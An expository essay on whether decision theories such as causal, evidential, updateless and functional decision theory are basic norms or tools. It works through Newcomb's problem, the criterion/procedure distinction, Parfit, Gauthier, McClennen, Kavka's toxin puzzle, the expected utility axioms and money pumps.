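# Are decision theories ends in themselves or tools for rational agents?

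## What a decision theory is, and what it means to hold one as an end or as a means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. A particular decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, values and options and identifies the rational option. These rules agree about nearly every choice people actually face. They disagree about a small family of strange cases, which philosophers have debated since 1969 without resolution.

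That long disagreement raises the question of why someone should follow any of these rules. She might follow one because it is correct and needs no further backing, much as she might accept a law of logic. Or she might follow it because it gets her things she wants, in which case she should drop it as soon as something better comes along. Any answer depends on what the rules are and on what it could mean to call a rule an end or a means.

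### The parts of a decision problem

Leonard Savage, the American statistician who gave the modern theory much of its shape in 1954, illustrated it with a cook making an omelette. She has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. Her *acts* are breaking the egg into the bowl and leaving it out. The *states* are the possibilities she is unsure about that affect the result, here that the egg is good or that it is rotten. An *outcome* is the result of a given act in a given state, such as a six-egg omelette or an omelette that has to be thrown away. Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that Savage meant an outcome to include everything the agent cares about, which becomes important once she cares about how she chooses.

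Two sets of numbers complete the problem. A *probability*, between 0 and 1, represents how likely the cook thinks a state is. A *utility* represents how much she wants an outcome. Suppose she thinks the egg has a 0.9 probability of being good, and her utilities are 10 for a six-egg omelette, 8 for a five-egg omelette and 0 for no omelette. Breaking the egg in is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and leaving it out is worth 8 whether or not the egg is good, so she should break it in. If she thought the probability was only 0.7, breaking it in would be worth 7 and she should leave it out.

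The figure she has worked out for each act is its *expected utility*: the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an act A and states S₁, S₂ and so on,

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

where Σᵢ means "add up over all the states", P(Sᵢ if A) is the probability of state Sᵢ if the agent does A, and U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in that state. Every theory discussed below is some version of the instruction to make expected utility as high as possible.

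### Two readings of "if"

The two standard theories differ in how they read the word "if" in that formula. Weirich (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, shows why the formula needs the word. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass his exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. He mistakenly treats his chance of passing as the same whatever he does. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out one remedy, which is to describe the problem using only states that are independent of the acts. But "independent" is ambiguous in the same way as "if", because an act can be evidence about a state without influencing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

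*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A) in the formula, which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. An EDT agent therefore chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. Richard Jeffrey, who set out the theory in 1965, thought of it as a ranking of news items, so the best act is the one the agent would be gladdest to learn she had performed.

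*Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses a causal probability, which is how likely it is that S *would* hold if the agent *were* to do A, keeping fixed everything the act doesn't influence. A CDT agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. Robert Stalnaker suggested this reading in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it into a theory in 1978. In Lewis's 1981 version, the states are hypotheses about what does and doesn't depend causally on the agent's act. She weights each hypothesis by how likely she thinks it is, and uses the same weights for every act.

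The two readings agree in the student's case, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of passing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that the theories can disagree only when something correlates with the agent's act for some reason other than being caused by it.

Two newer theories were developed mostly outside academic philosophy. An agent who follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT) acts on the policy that looks best given her prior beliefs, the ones she had before she learned her present situation. A *policy* is a plan that assigns an act to every situation she might face. Wei Dai sketched the first version of UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on the forum LessWrong, for the case of a computer program choosing its output.

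An agent who follows *functional decision theory* (FDT) chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever anything runs or predicts that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators have no effect on each other, but they must give the same answer to the same sum.

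### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published the case in which these theories recommend different choices, and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who had thought of it. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. Box B holds the million if the predictor expected her to take only B, and is empty if the predictor expected her to take both. Forecasts like this one have been right 99% of the time, the predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

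| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let each dollar count as one unit of utility. An EDT agent lets her act count as evidence about the forecast, so the probability that B is full is 0.99 on the supposition that she takes one box and 0.01 on the supposition that she takes both:

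One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff. On these payoffs the two options break even when the predictor is 50.05% accurate, so she would take one box even if the predictor did only slightly better than a coin toss.

A CDT agent points out that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now will move it. Call the probability that B is full p. Since her act has no influence on p, the same p goes into both sums:

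One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. The table shows this without probabilities, since the lower row pays $1,000 more than the upper row in each column. Philosophers say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. Weirich holds that even a perfect predictor would not change this, because an agent who one-boxes would then be certain of her million but still would have done better by taking both.

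EDT does not always lead to one-boxing. An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes can't calculate the value of taking one, because the conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Jeffrey later added a condition, ratifiability, which permits an act only if it still has the highest expected utility supposing the agent has decided on it. With this condition, EDT agents take both boxes. Here "EDT" means the version without ratifiability.

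FDT and UDT agents take one box. An FDT agent calculates the same $990,000 and $11,000 as the EDT agent, but she does so because the predictor was in effect working out what her algorithm would do. The two agents choose differently in the more realistic cases that Weirich mentions, where an illness and an attractive habit share a common cause, so the habit is a sign of the illness but doesn't produce it. A plain EDT agent gives up the habit, while an FDT agent keeps it, as a CDT agent does, because the illness doesn't depend on a prediction of anyone's reasoning.

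### The transparent version

In 2006 Gary Drescher described a variant that many people find harder to accept. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

A CDT agent takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. This time the EDT agent does the same. In the opaque version, her choice was evidence about what was in B. Here she has seen that B is full, and once she takes that into account, the probability that it is full is 1 whichever act she considers, so the two acts differ only by the extra $1,000.

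FDT and UDT agents leave the $1,000 where it is. They don't treat the sight of the full box as settled when they compare their options, because whether they ever get to see a full box depends on how they would respond to one. Suppose an agent would take both boxes if she found B empty. Then her two candidate ways of responding to a *full* box come out as follows, where the 1% is the chance that the predictor gets her wrong:

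Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) argues that this gets the case wrong. Taking both boxes guarantees the agent $1,000 more than taking one, and Schwarz regards that as decisive, though he grants that almost all one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent inclined to take the extra money will find an empty box 99 times in 100.

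The transparent version of the case is useful because both sides have the facts right, including what is in the box. In the opaque version, the dispute might seem to be about what the agent ought to believe is there. In the transparent version, the agent who leaves $1,000 behind gives up money she can see, and doing so will get her nothing more. This raises the question of what supports her rule.

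### Ends, means and rules

The usual vocabulary for this comes from a distinction between two kinds of value. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates it with a trip to the shops. Someone wants chocolate. So she wants to get to the supermarket, so she wants to be in her car, so she wants her keys. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and at once she has no use for the keys. She still wants chocolate, and orders some from elsewhere. The keys had *instrumental value*, the worth something has because of what it leads to. The chocolate, at least in this story, had *terminal value*: she wanted it for its own sake. (Perhaps what she really wanted was the pleasure of eating it, and the chocolate was one more link in the chain. People are often unsure where their own chains stop.)

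Terminal values enter the expected utility formula as utilities, while instrumental values follow from the probabilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so the injection has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.3 for doing nothing. The injection has this value even though her sibling doesn't care about penicillin itself. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the injection would lose its value, but the utilities would not change.

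In this picture, a decision theory is the rule for combining the utilities of outcomes with the probabilities of states. Because the rule is separate from the things it combines, asking whether CDT is one of the agent's terminal values doesn't quite make sense as stated. There is more than one way to restate the question so that it makes sense.

Philosophers often call decision theory a theory of *instrumental rationality* because it concerns taking suitable means to one's ends. Others, as Buchak observes, call it a theory of consistency among preferences. Both labels describe the theory's subject matter, so the word "instrumental" does not imply that the theory is itself a means.

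### Three things "terminal" could mean

Calling a decision theory terminal may mean that the agent wants to choose by that rule for its own sake. The agent in front of the two full boxes, for example, may care about being someone who sticks to the best plan, and be willing to give up the $1,000 for that. Savage's notion of an outcome is broad enough to include everything she cares about, so "a million dollars, and I kept to the plan" is a different outcome from "a million and a thousand, and I broke it", and she can give the first a higher utility. But with those utilities, a CDT agent would also take one box. Once her attachment to the plan is included in the utilities, it is no longer a reason to prefer UDT to CDT as the rule for acting on them.

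Some people have read updateless agents in roughly this way. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010), one critic reads the suggestion as almost that the agent runs its algorithm because running it "constitutes the essence of rightness". He objects that this only gives the whole procedure official approval, without explaining how the agent decides. The suggestion does seem empty as an explanation of the procedure, but it is coherent as a description of something an agent might want.

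Calling a decision theory "terminal" can also mean that no further norm justifies it. Some norms must have this status, because justification has to stop somewhere. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that good performance alone offers little guidance about what to believe or do, and that we also need principles we don't accept for their results. One of their examples, from the theory of belief, is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Someone might give "choose the act with the best effects" the same standing. She need not enjoy living by it, and could even wish that something else were true. By contrast, Buchak cites Patrick Maher, who suggested in 1993 that expected utility theory has no conclusive intuitive argument in its favour but can be justified by its results, which would mean it isn't terminal in this sense.

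Another claim is that the theory is built into the agent as a part it will not revise. A programmer could store a choice rule where the program cannot overwrite it, and the program would go on using that rule whatever it learned. This would not show that the program wants the rule or that the rule is any good. Humans are mostly not built this way, which is why they argue about decision theory. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could move someone who wasn't born an updateless agent to start acting like one. It looks for an answer that doesn't already assume UDT, since acting updatelessly can mean doing something that looks bad from one's current perspective.

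A theory can be terminal in one of these ways but not in another. The clearest example is a familiar defence of CDT. Weirich describes a causal decision theorist who believes that two-boxing is rational, but that anyone expecting to meet the predictor should first cultivate a disposition to one-box. She does not justify CDT by anything more basic, yet CDT itself gives her reason to stop acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. Their objection depends on the assumption that the norm we use to judge choices must also be the method we use to make them, which a defender of CDT can reject.

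Conversely, a gambler might love choosing by elaborate calculation, and pay for the chance to do it, while agreeing that the calculation has no special claim to be rational. The program with the locked rule has to follow that rule whether or not anyone could justify it. So a proof that agents would abandon CDT, given the chance, would show that CDT is not a fixed part of them, but would leave open whether it is a basic norm.

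Most of the dispute is about what justifies a decision theory, and there are four main answers. The first is that the right decision theory is a basic norm, so it makes no more sense to ask what purpose it serves than to ask what purpose is served by contradictions being false. The second is that a decision theory is a tool, and the one to use is the one whose users tend to get the most of what they want. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "Utility has primacy". The third is that holding a decision theory expresses what an agent values, as caring about keeping one's word does, so two people could disagree about the full boxes without either being mistaken. The fourth is that there is no fact about which theory is correct, however strongly people feel about the $1,000.

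## A standard for judging choices and a method for making them

Weirich's causal decision theorist approves of two-boxing but advises people to become one-boxers. She separates her standard for judging choices from the method people use to make them. Moral philosophers made this distinction first, when they argued about whether anyone could live as a utilitarian.

### Where the distinction comes from

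Act-utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if it does at least as much good as any alternative. By the 1960s their critics thought, for several reasons, that nobody could live by this. Suppose you see a man drowning. If you stop to compare the consequences of helping and not helping, he will drown before you finish. Calculating also leads to a regress. To choose between acts A and B, you calculate. But calculating is itself an act, C, so you ought to calculate whether to do C, which is a further act, D, and so on.

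Richard Brandt gave the example of a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to save fuel by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that most of the English will comply, that England won't lose the war because of a few warm rooms, and that he will add to the total good by heating his own to 70°F. But if everyone reasoned this way, England would lose the war.

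Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such arguments confuse two things a moral theory might provide, namely an account of what makes right acts right and a procedure for deciding what to do. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (roughly, "What should we expect of act-utilitarianism?"), went through the examples in detail. He accepted that stopping to compare consequences may be a terrible way to find the right act, but the right act could still be the one that does the most good. Similarly, someone in a burning building who tries to work out from Newton's laws whether the jump will kill her will die in the fire, but nobody thinks this shows that the laws are false.

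Separating the standard from the method also changes how we see the Frenchman's case. As a claim about which acts are right, utilitarianism does not imply that everyone may turn up the heating, because the war effort would be harmed if everyone did. The fault lies in the Frenchman's method, which other people could copy with bad results. Bales thinks the account of rightness helps us choose a better method, because we can judge rules of thumb by whether adopting them would lead to more right acts.

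Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, named both the method and the standard. *Subjective consequentialism*, the method, is the view that you should approach every choice by trying to work out which act would do the most good. *Objective consequentialism*, the standard, is the view that the right act is whichever available act would in fact do the most good, however you choose it. Railton mentions a timid employee who knows he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, so if he should ask, he should ask without deliberating. Railton's tennis player wins more often once he stops thinking about winning and becomes absorbed in the game. He still wants to win, since he would drop the new attitude if it made him play worse.

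These people act well by the standard they accept because they don't consult it. Railton goes further and describes a man who acts badly by that standard but should still stay as he is. Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip. He could have stayed at home and sent the fare to Oxfam to pay for a well in a drought-stricken village, and he knows that this would have done more good. Railton concludes that Juan did the wrong thing. But to be someone who would have sent the money, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might well become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his whole life. So Juan ought to have a character that sometimes leads him to act wrongly.

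Railton thinks the best character a person could have will sometimes lead to acts with worse results than the alternatives, and that such acts are wrong. He therefore refuses to change the standard to count an act as right if it comes from the best character.

Railton also considers an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly whenever people fail to reason like followers of Kant. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton does not think this would make consequentialism false, because a theory's truth does not depend on whether people would do well to accept it. He adds that a consequentialist who insisted on one way of making decisions, whatever its consequences, would contradict herself.

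### Criteria and procedures in decision theory

The same division applies to rational choice. A *criterion of rational choice* is the standard by which a choice counts as rational, whether or not the agent consults it. A *decision procedure* is the method the agent actually uses to choose. "CDT" can refer to either a claim about which choices are rational or a routine of listing the options, estimating the effects of each and taking the best.

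This distinction allows a mixed answer to whether a decision theory is an end or a means. The criterion can be basic, with nothing further to justify it, while the procedure is a tool. Adopting a procedure is an act with its own effects, so a person can judge it by her criterion, as she would any other act, and adopt whichever procedure does best by that criterion.

In one respect, the cases from ethics are less serious than the ones decision theorists worry about. The bystander and the timid employee have trouble because people are slow and easily rattled. With unlimited speed and steady nerves, they could safely calculate every time. But someone who calculates flawlessly still loses money to Newcomb's predictor, because the predictor responds to the kind of chooser she is. Railton's demon is closer to Newcomb's predictor, because being better at a way of reasoning doesn't help when others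 reward or punish people for using it.

In 2019 the researcher Ben Garfinkel used the distinction to explain why academic philosophers and people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) so often seemed to be talking past each other. In an exchange with MIRI researchers on the Effective Altruism Forum, he proposed separate labels for the two kinds of theory. An "R" marks a claim about which choices are rational, and a "P" marks a procedure that someone could run. Extending his pattern to UDT gives four items:

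| | Claim about which choices are rational | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | R_CDT: a choice is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value | P_CDT: make only the choices that R_CDT counts as rational |
| UDT | R_UDT: a choice is rational only if it comes from the procedure that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it all her life | P_UDT: make only the choices that R_UDT counts as rational |

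Garfinkel's impression was that philosophers who discuss CDT mostly mean R_CDT, while people in AI safety mostly mean P_CDT. Someone who believes R_CDT has no general reason to run P_CDT. Garfinkel, who had some sympathy with CDT, knew of no defender of it who wanted to build machines that always chose as CDT recommends.

He also pointed out that rival criteria may recommend the same procedure. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a believer in R_UDT thinks that leaving the $1,000 behind is rational. A believer in R_CDT thinks that leaving it is irrational, but that it was rational beforehand to adopt a procedure that leads to this choice. The two could write the same computer program and disagree only about whether to call its choices rational. Garfinkel later became less sure how far this agreement extends. The criteria might favour different procedures where an agent's choices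 correlate with those of others she cannot influence.

The MIRI side denied that they were offering only a procedure. They said they cared mainly about the criterion, and that FDT's name reflects this: an agent satisfies the theory if she makes the right choices in the right situations, whatever mental steps she takes. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they also counted it against R_CDT that it doesn't endorse its own use.

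Garfinkel agreed that this was some evidence against R_CDT. He thought R_UDT had a worse problem, because its supporters must sometimes call a choice rational when the agent knows for certain that it will make things worse. He admitted that he could defend this ranking only as an intuition. MIRI replied that a policy of never making things worse makes things worse overall. That may well be true, but Garfinkel's principle is about single choices, so someone who judges choices one at a time can accept MIRI's claim about the policy and still keep the principle.

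### Making oneself irrational on purpose

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the best-known example of a rational choice that leads to irrational ones, building on ideas from the economist Thomas Schelling. A man breaks into Parfit's house and threatens to start shooting Parfit's children unless Parfit opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are on their way but won't arrive in time.

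Both obvious responses are bad. If Parfit hands over the gold, the robber will have a strong reason to kill the witnesses. If Parfit refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious about the others. Parfit instead drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. When the robber tortures him, Parfit says that it is agony and asks him to continue. Because threats no longer work on Parfit, the robber can't get the safe open. He also has less to fear from a witness in this condition, so his best option is to run.

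Taking the drug was rational, since it gave the family their best chance of surviving. The things Parfit does under its influence are irrational, as he readily accepts. These judgments are consistent because they concern different acts, done at different times with different options. He reasons the same way about the theory that each person should do what is best for herself. It may be in her interest to become trustworthy, even though a trustworthy person will sometimes keep an agreement when breaking it would be better for her. The theory then gives her reason to become someone who sometimes acts against it, and Parfit does not think this refutes the theory.

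The robbery is a fairly easy case because a drug is available. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) argues that acts which bind us deserve no special status. A person who can irrevocably commit herself has one more option than a person who can't, and so faces a different decision problem. CDT and its rivals can all recommend taking such an option when it is beneficial. They begin to disagree when there is no drug and the agent will later be free to do whatever then seems best.

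### Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

Greene discusses a case of this kind that David Gauthier adapted from Hume. My crops will be ready to harvest next week and yours the week after. We would both do better by helping each other than by working alone. But once you have helped me, helping you takes work and gains me nothing. Suppose I care only about my own harvest and can't commit myself in advance to helping you. If you can tell that I won't return the favour, you won't help me, and we will each harvest alone.

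Greene puts arbitrary figures on this. My crops are worth $1,000,000 to me with your help and nothing without it, and helping you would cost me $1,000. You have a 90% chance of helping me if I am someone who would return the help, and a 10% chance if I am not. I would then expect:

If I would return the help: 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100

If I would not: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

In Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a *straightforward maximizer* always takes the act with the highest expected utility. A *constrained maximizer* keeps to a mutually beneficial arrangement even when she could gain by cheating, as long as she expects the others to keep to it too. If people can see each other's dispositions well enough, constrained maximizers do better, because others are willing to make arrangements with them.

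Gauthier concluded from this that it is rational to have the disposition one can expect to do best with, and that an act is rational when a rational disposition leads to it. On his view, I should help with your harvest, and doing so would not be a mistake.

Parfit accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second. If a rational disposition always made the acts it produced rational, it would have been rational for the drugged man to ask the robber to go on torturing him. Gauthier has a fair reply to that example, since a man in a drugged frenzy isn't exercising a disposition to choose. But Parfit's objection doesn't depend on the drug. He can say of the farmer, as Railton says of Juan, that it is good he has this disposition even though it will sometimes lead him to choose the worse option.

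Edward McClennen reached a conclusion close to Gauthier's by thinking about plans. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* sets out three conditions that McClennen thought a rational planner might be expected to satisfy. *Dynamic consistency* requires that a plan acceptable at the start remain acceptable as she carries it out, if she learns nothing new. *Normal and extensive form coincidence* requires her to aim for the same outcome whether she reaches it through one choice or several. *Separability* requires her to judge each later stage of a plan as if she were facing that choice for the first time.

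Each condition sounds reasonable, but they clash when an agent's preferences shift. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to go to a party. She would most like to go and have one drink. Her second choice is to stay at home, and the worst outcome is to go and drink all night. She knows that once she is there, drinking all night will look better to her than stopping at one. She can plan in three ways:

| Way of planning | What Ann does | Condition she gives up |
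|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Goes, meaning to have one drink, and drinks all night | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Foresees this and stays at home | Normal and extensive form coincidence |
| Resolute | Goes, has one drink and leaves | Separability |

Ann gets her worst outcome if she is myopic, her second best if she is sophisticated, and the one she most wanted only if she is resolute. McClennen argued that this makes resolute choice rational. A resolute Ann could still order another drink, but she treats the matter as settled. According to Verbeek, McClennen limited the claim to cases where the earlier and later selves can agree on which outcome is best. Ann at the party might still prefer one drink there to an evening at home, which is what she would have got if she couldn't trust herself.

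### The toxin puzzle

Harvests and promises involve other people, so someone might think I should help you because cheating you would be unfair. Gregory Kavka published a case in 1983 that removes this complication. In the version retold in *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers 2010), a billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time comes, and you are free to change your mind. Kavka ruled out tricks such as making a side bet that you will drink it or hiring a hypnotist to give you the intention.

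The million is harder to win than it looks. By the afternoon you will either have it or not, so drinking will get you nothing except a day of pain, and you can see this at midnight. If you expect to have no reason to drink, and expect to act reasonably, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to drink. Kavka thought of intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for the act. The million is a reason to have the intention, not a reason to drink.

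The case still works if the mind-reader is imperfect. Wapner (2024) reports estimates of 0.70 to 0.80 for the accuracy of current lie detection, both in accepting true statements and in catching false ones. At 0.75, a person who sincerely intends to drink and says so has a 75% chance of the million, while a person who lies about it has a 25% chance, so the intention is worth $500,000 in expectation.

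On Gauthier and McClennen's view, you should drink the toxin. A resolute planner can form the intention to drink because she will carry it out, so she gets the million dollars and is ill for a day. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, she prefers that outcome to staying healthy without the million, which is what someone who reasons afresh each time can expect.

On Parfit's view, you should make yourself into someone who would drink the toxin, if you know how to. Drinking it would still be irrational, and if you lost the intention at noon, with the money already in the bank, you should not drink. He can accept that people who reason this way will probably never get the million. They are unlucky that the billionaire is rewarding an intention they can't form.

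Verbeek notices that resoluteness is useful here in an unusual way. A procedure is normally useful because it leads you to good choices, but the billionaire pays the resolute person for being resolute, before she has carried out any choice. Someone who thinks we should accept rules for their results will count this money in favour of resoluteness, like any other benefit. A critic will compare it to being paid to believe something. The money may make the belief worth having, but it is no evidence that the belief is true.

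So the puzzle shows where the two sides disagree. Parfit needs separability, or something very like it, which is the principle that whether an act is rational depends on what the agent can bring about from that point on. Gauthier and McClennen need the premise that if it was rational to form a disposition or adopt a plan, and nothing unexpected has happened, it is rational to act on it. The formula for expected utility doesn't settle the disagreement, because one can apply it to single acts or to whole plans. More stories about resolute people getting rich won't settle it either, because Parfit already agrees that they get rich.

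### Threats that fail

Gauthier came to think that his premise was too strong because threats pose a problem for it. Suppose a shop owner threatens to start a ruinous price war if a rival opens across the road. He has a 95% chance of scaring the rival off if he means it, and no chance if he doesn't. Scaring the rival off has a utility of 100 for him, a price war has a utility of −500, and any other outcome has a utility of 0. Being disposed to carry out the threat has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, so the disposition is worth having.

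Suppose the rival opens anyway. On Gauthier's original view, the shopkeeper should start the war and lose 500, because a rational disposition leads him to. This is much harder to accept than returning your neighbour's help, because the shopkeeper will be ruined by carrying out a threat that has already failed. The farmer who pays his $1,000 is still far better off than if he had never made the arrangement.

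In the early 1990s Gauthier changed the test to reflect this difference. Under the new test, an agent should continue with a plan only if she can expect to do better by continuing than she would have done by never adopting it. Helping with the harvest passes, and so does drinking the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Starting the price war fails, because it would leave the shopkeeper with less than the 0 he would have had if he had never made the threat.

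The revised test gives more believable answers, but a shopkeeper who follows it can't make the threat work if his rival can tell that he follows it, so he loses the expected gain of 70. If all that mattered was which disposition does best, Gauthier should have kept the old test. By giving it up, he limited how far a disposition's expected results can make the acts that follow from it rational.

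## Whether the expected utility axioms are means to the agent's ends

Gauthier, Parfit and McClennen disagree about plans and dispositions, but the calculations behind their cases all weight utilities by probabilities and add them up, as CDT and EDT agents do. If a decision theory is a tool, this shared part should be a tool too, and someone who chooses by expected utility should be able to explain how it gets her more of what she wants than another method would. The usual explanation starts from a few simple conditions on preferences, called axioms.

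### The axioms and what follows from them

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set of axioms in the 1940s. Their theory is about *lotteries*, which yield one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. In the form textbooks now use, there are four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them |
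| Transitivity | If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C |
| Continuity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when she would otherwise get the same thing, C, in both cases |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *representation theorem* shows that if an agent satisfies all four axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

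An example shows how the proof works. Suppose the best outcome for someone is a week's holiday, with a utility of 1, and the worst is no holiday, with a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of the week, with no holiday otherwise, that she likes exactly as much as a guaranteed weekend away. If this chance is 60%, the weekend has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose she can have either a 50% chance of the weekend or a 25% chance of the week, with no holiday otherwise. By independence, we can replace the weekend with the gamble she likes equally well, which turns the first lottery into a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of the week. She prefers that to a 25% chance, so she prefers the first lottery, which has the higher expected utility (0.3 rather than 0.25).

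She did not need to calculate any of this. The figure of 0.6 came from her preferences, so it can't be her reason for having them. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) notes that most decision theorists, especially in economics, regard utilities as constructs of this kind, and that many of them say the same of probabilities, which Savage's version of the theorem also derives from preferences. On this reading, expected utility theory requires the agent to choose *as if* she were maximizing expected utility, which she could do by habit or by following good advice. The theorem therefore supports at most a criterion of rational choice, not a decision procedure.

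The axioms also don't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem, because EDT and CDT agents can both satisfy all four axioms and still disagree about which lottery one-boxing corresponds to.

Someone who breaks an axiom might say that she doesn't care whether her choices look like those of an expected utility maximizer. To persuade her, we would have to show that breaking it deprives her of something she does care about.

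### Running a money pump

The standard attempt to show this is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent with what she started with, minus some money. It is usually aimed at people whose preferences run in a circle. This may sound like mere confusion, but such preferences can come from a sensible-looking rule. Savage described a rule for people who have no idea how likely the possible states are. The agent asks of each option how much worse it could turn out than the best alternative she had, and picks the option for which this greatest possible regret is smallest. Verbeek gives figures that we can treat as the payoffs of three betting tickets on a race:

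| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| Ticket C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

If she chooses between A and B, her greatest possible regret is $5 with A (if horse 1 wins) and $9 with B (if horse 3 wins), so she prefers A. Between B and C, the figures are $5 and $10, so she prefers B. Between C and A, they are $6 and $8, so she prefers C. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

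Suppose she holds C, and a dealer charges 50 cents for each swap:

1. She prefers B to C, so she pays 50 cents and swaps C for B.
2. She prefers A to B, so she pays 50 cents and swaps B for A.
3. She prefers C to A, so she pays 50 cents and swaps A for C.

She has the ticket she began with and $1.50 less. After ten rounds, she will have lost $15. She has followed a *dominated strategy*, a plan certain to leave her worse off than another available plan, in this case refusing to trade.

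This argument assumes that she cares enough about each swap to pay the fee (here she would accept any fee below $1), that her preferences stay the same as she loses money, and that a dealer knows her preferences. It also assumes that she considers each offer without thinking about the next, which makes her a myopic planner in the terms McClennen used for Ann's party.

This pump fails if she looks ahead and knows that the dealer will make only these three offers. She sees that if she swaps B for A, she will then swap A for C. She prefers B to C, so she refuses the second offer. She has paid 50 cents for a ticket that she prefers to her original one even after paying.

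But the dealer can make different offers to someone who looks ahead. This time she starts with A. He first offers to leave her alone for 50 cents. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, for free, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C in exchange for A. She reasons backwards. She would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B, and she would rather pay 50 cents and keep A. So she pays him, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

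A resolute planner keeps A without paying anything, but she must be ready to refuse C at the last offer, even though she prefers it to A when she compares only those two. Verbeek thinks that someone who wants to avoid regret should be resolute in a case like this, because what she could have had earlier still matters to her. When she compares all three tickets, her greatest possible regret is $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C, so she should keep A.

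The argument also assumes that a single decision-maker makes the choices that lead to the loss. Clifton and DiGiovanni mention Brian Hedden's "time-slice" view of rationality, on which a person at one time and the same person later are separate decision-makers. If that view is right, the later one has no duty to avoid a loss that results only from her choices combined with the earlier one's.

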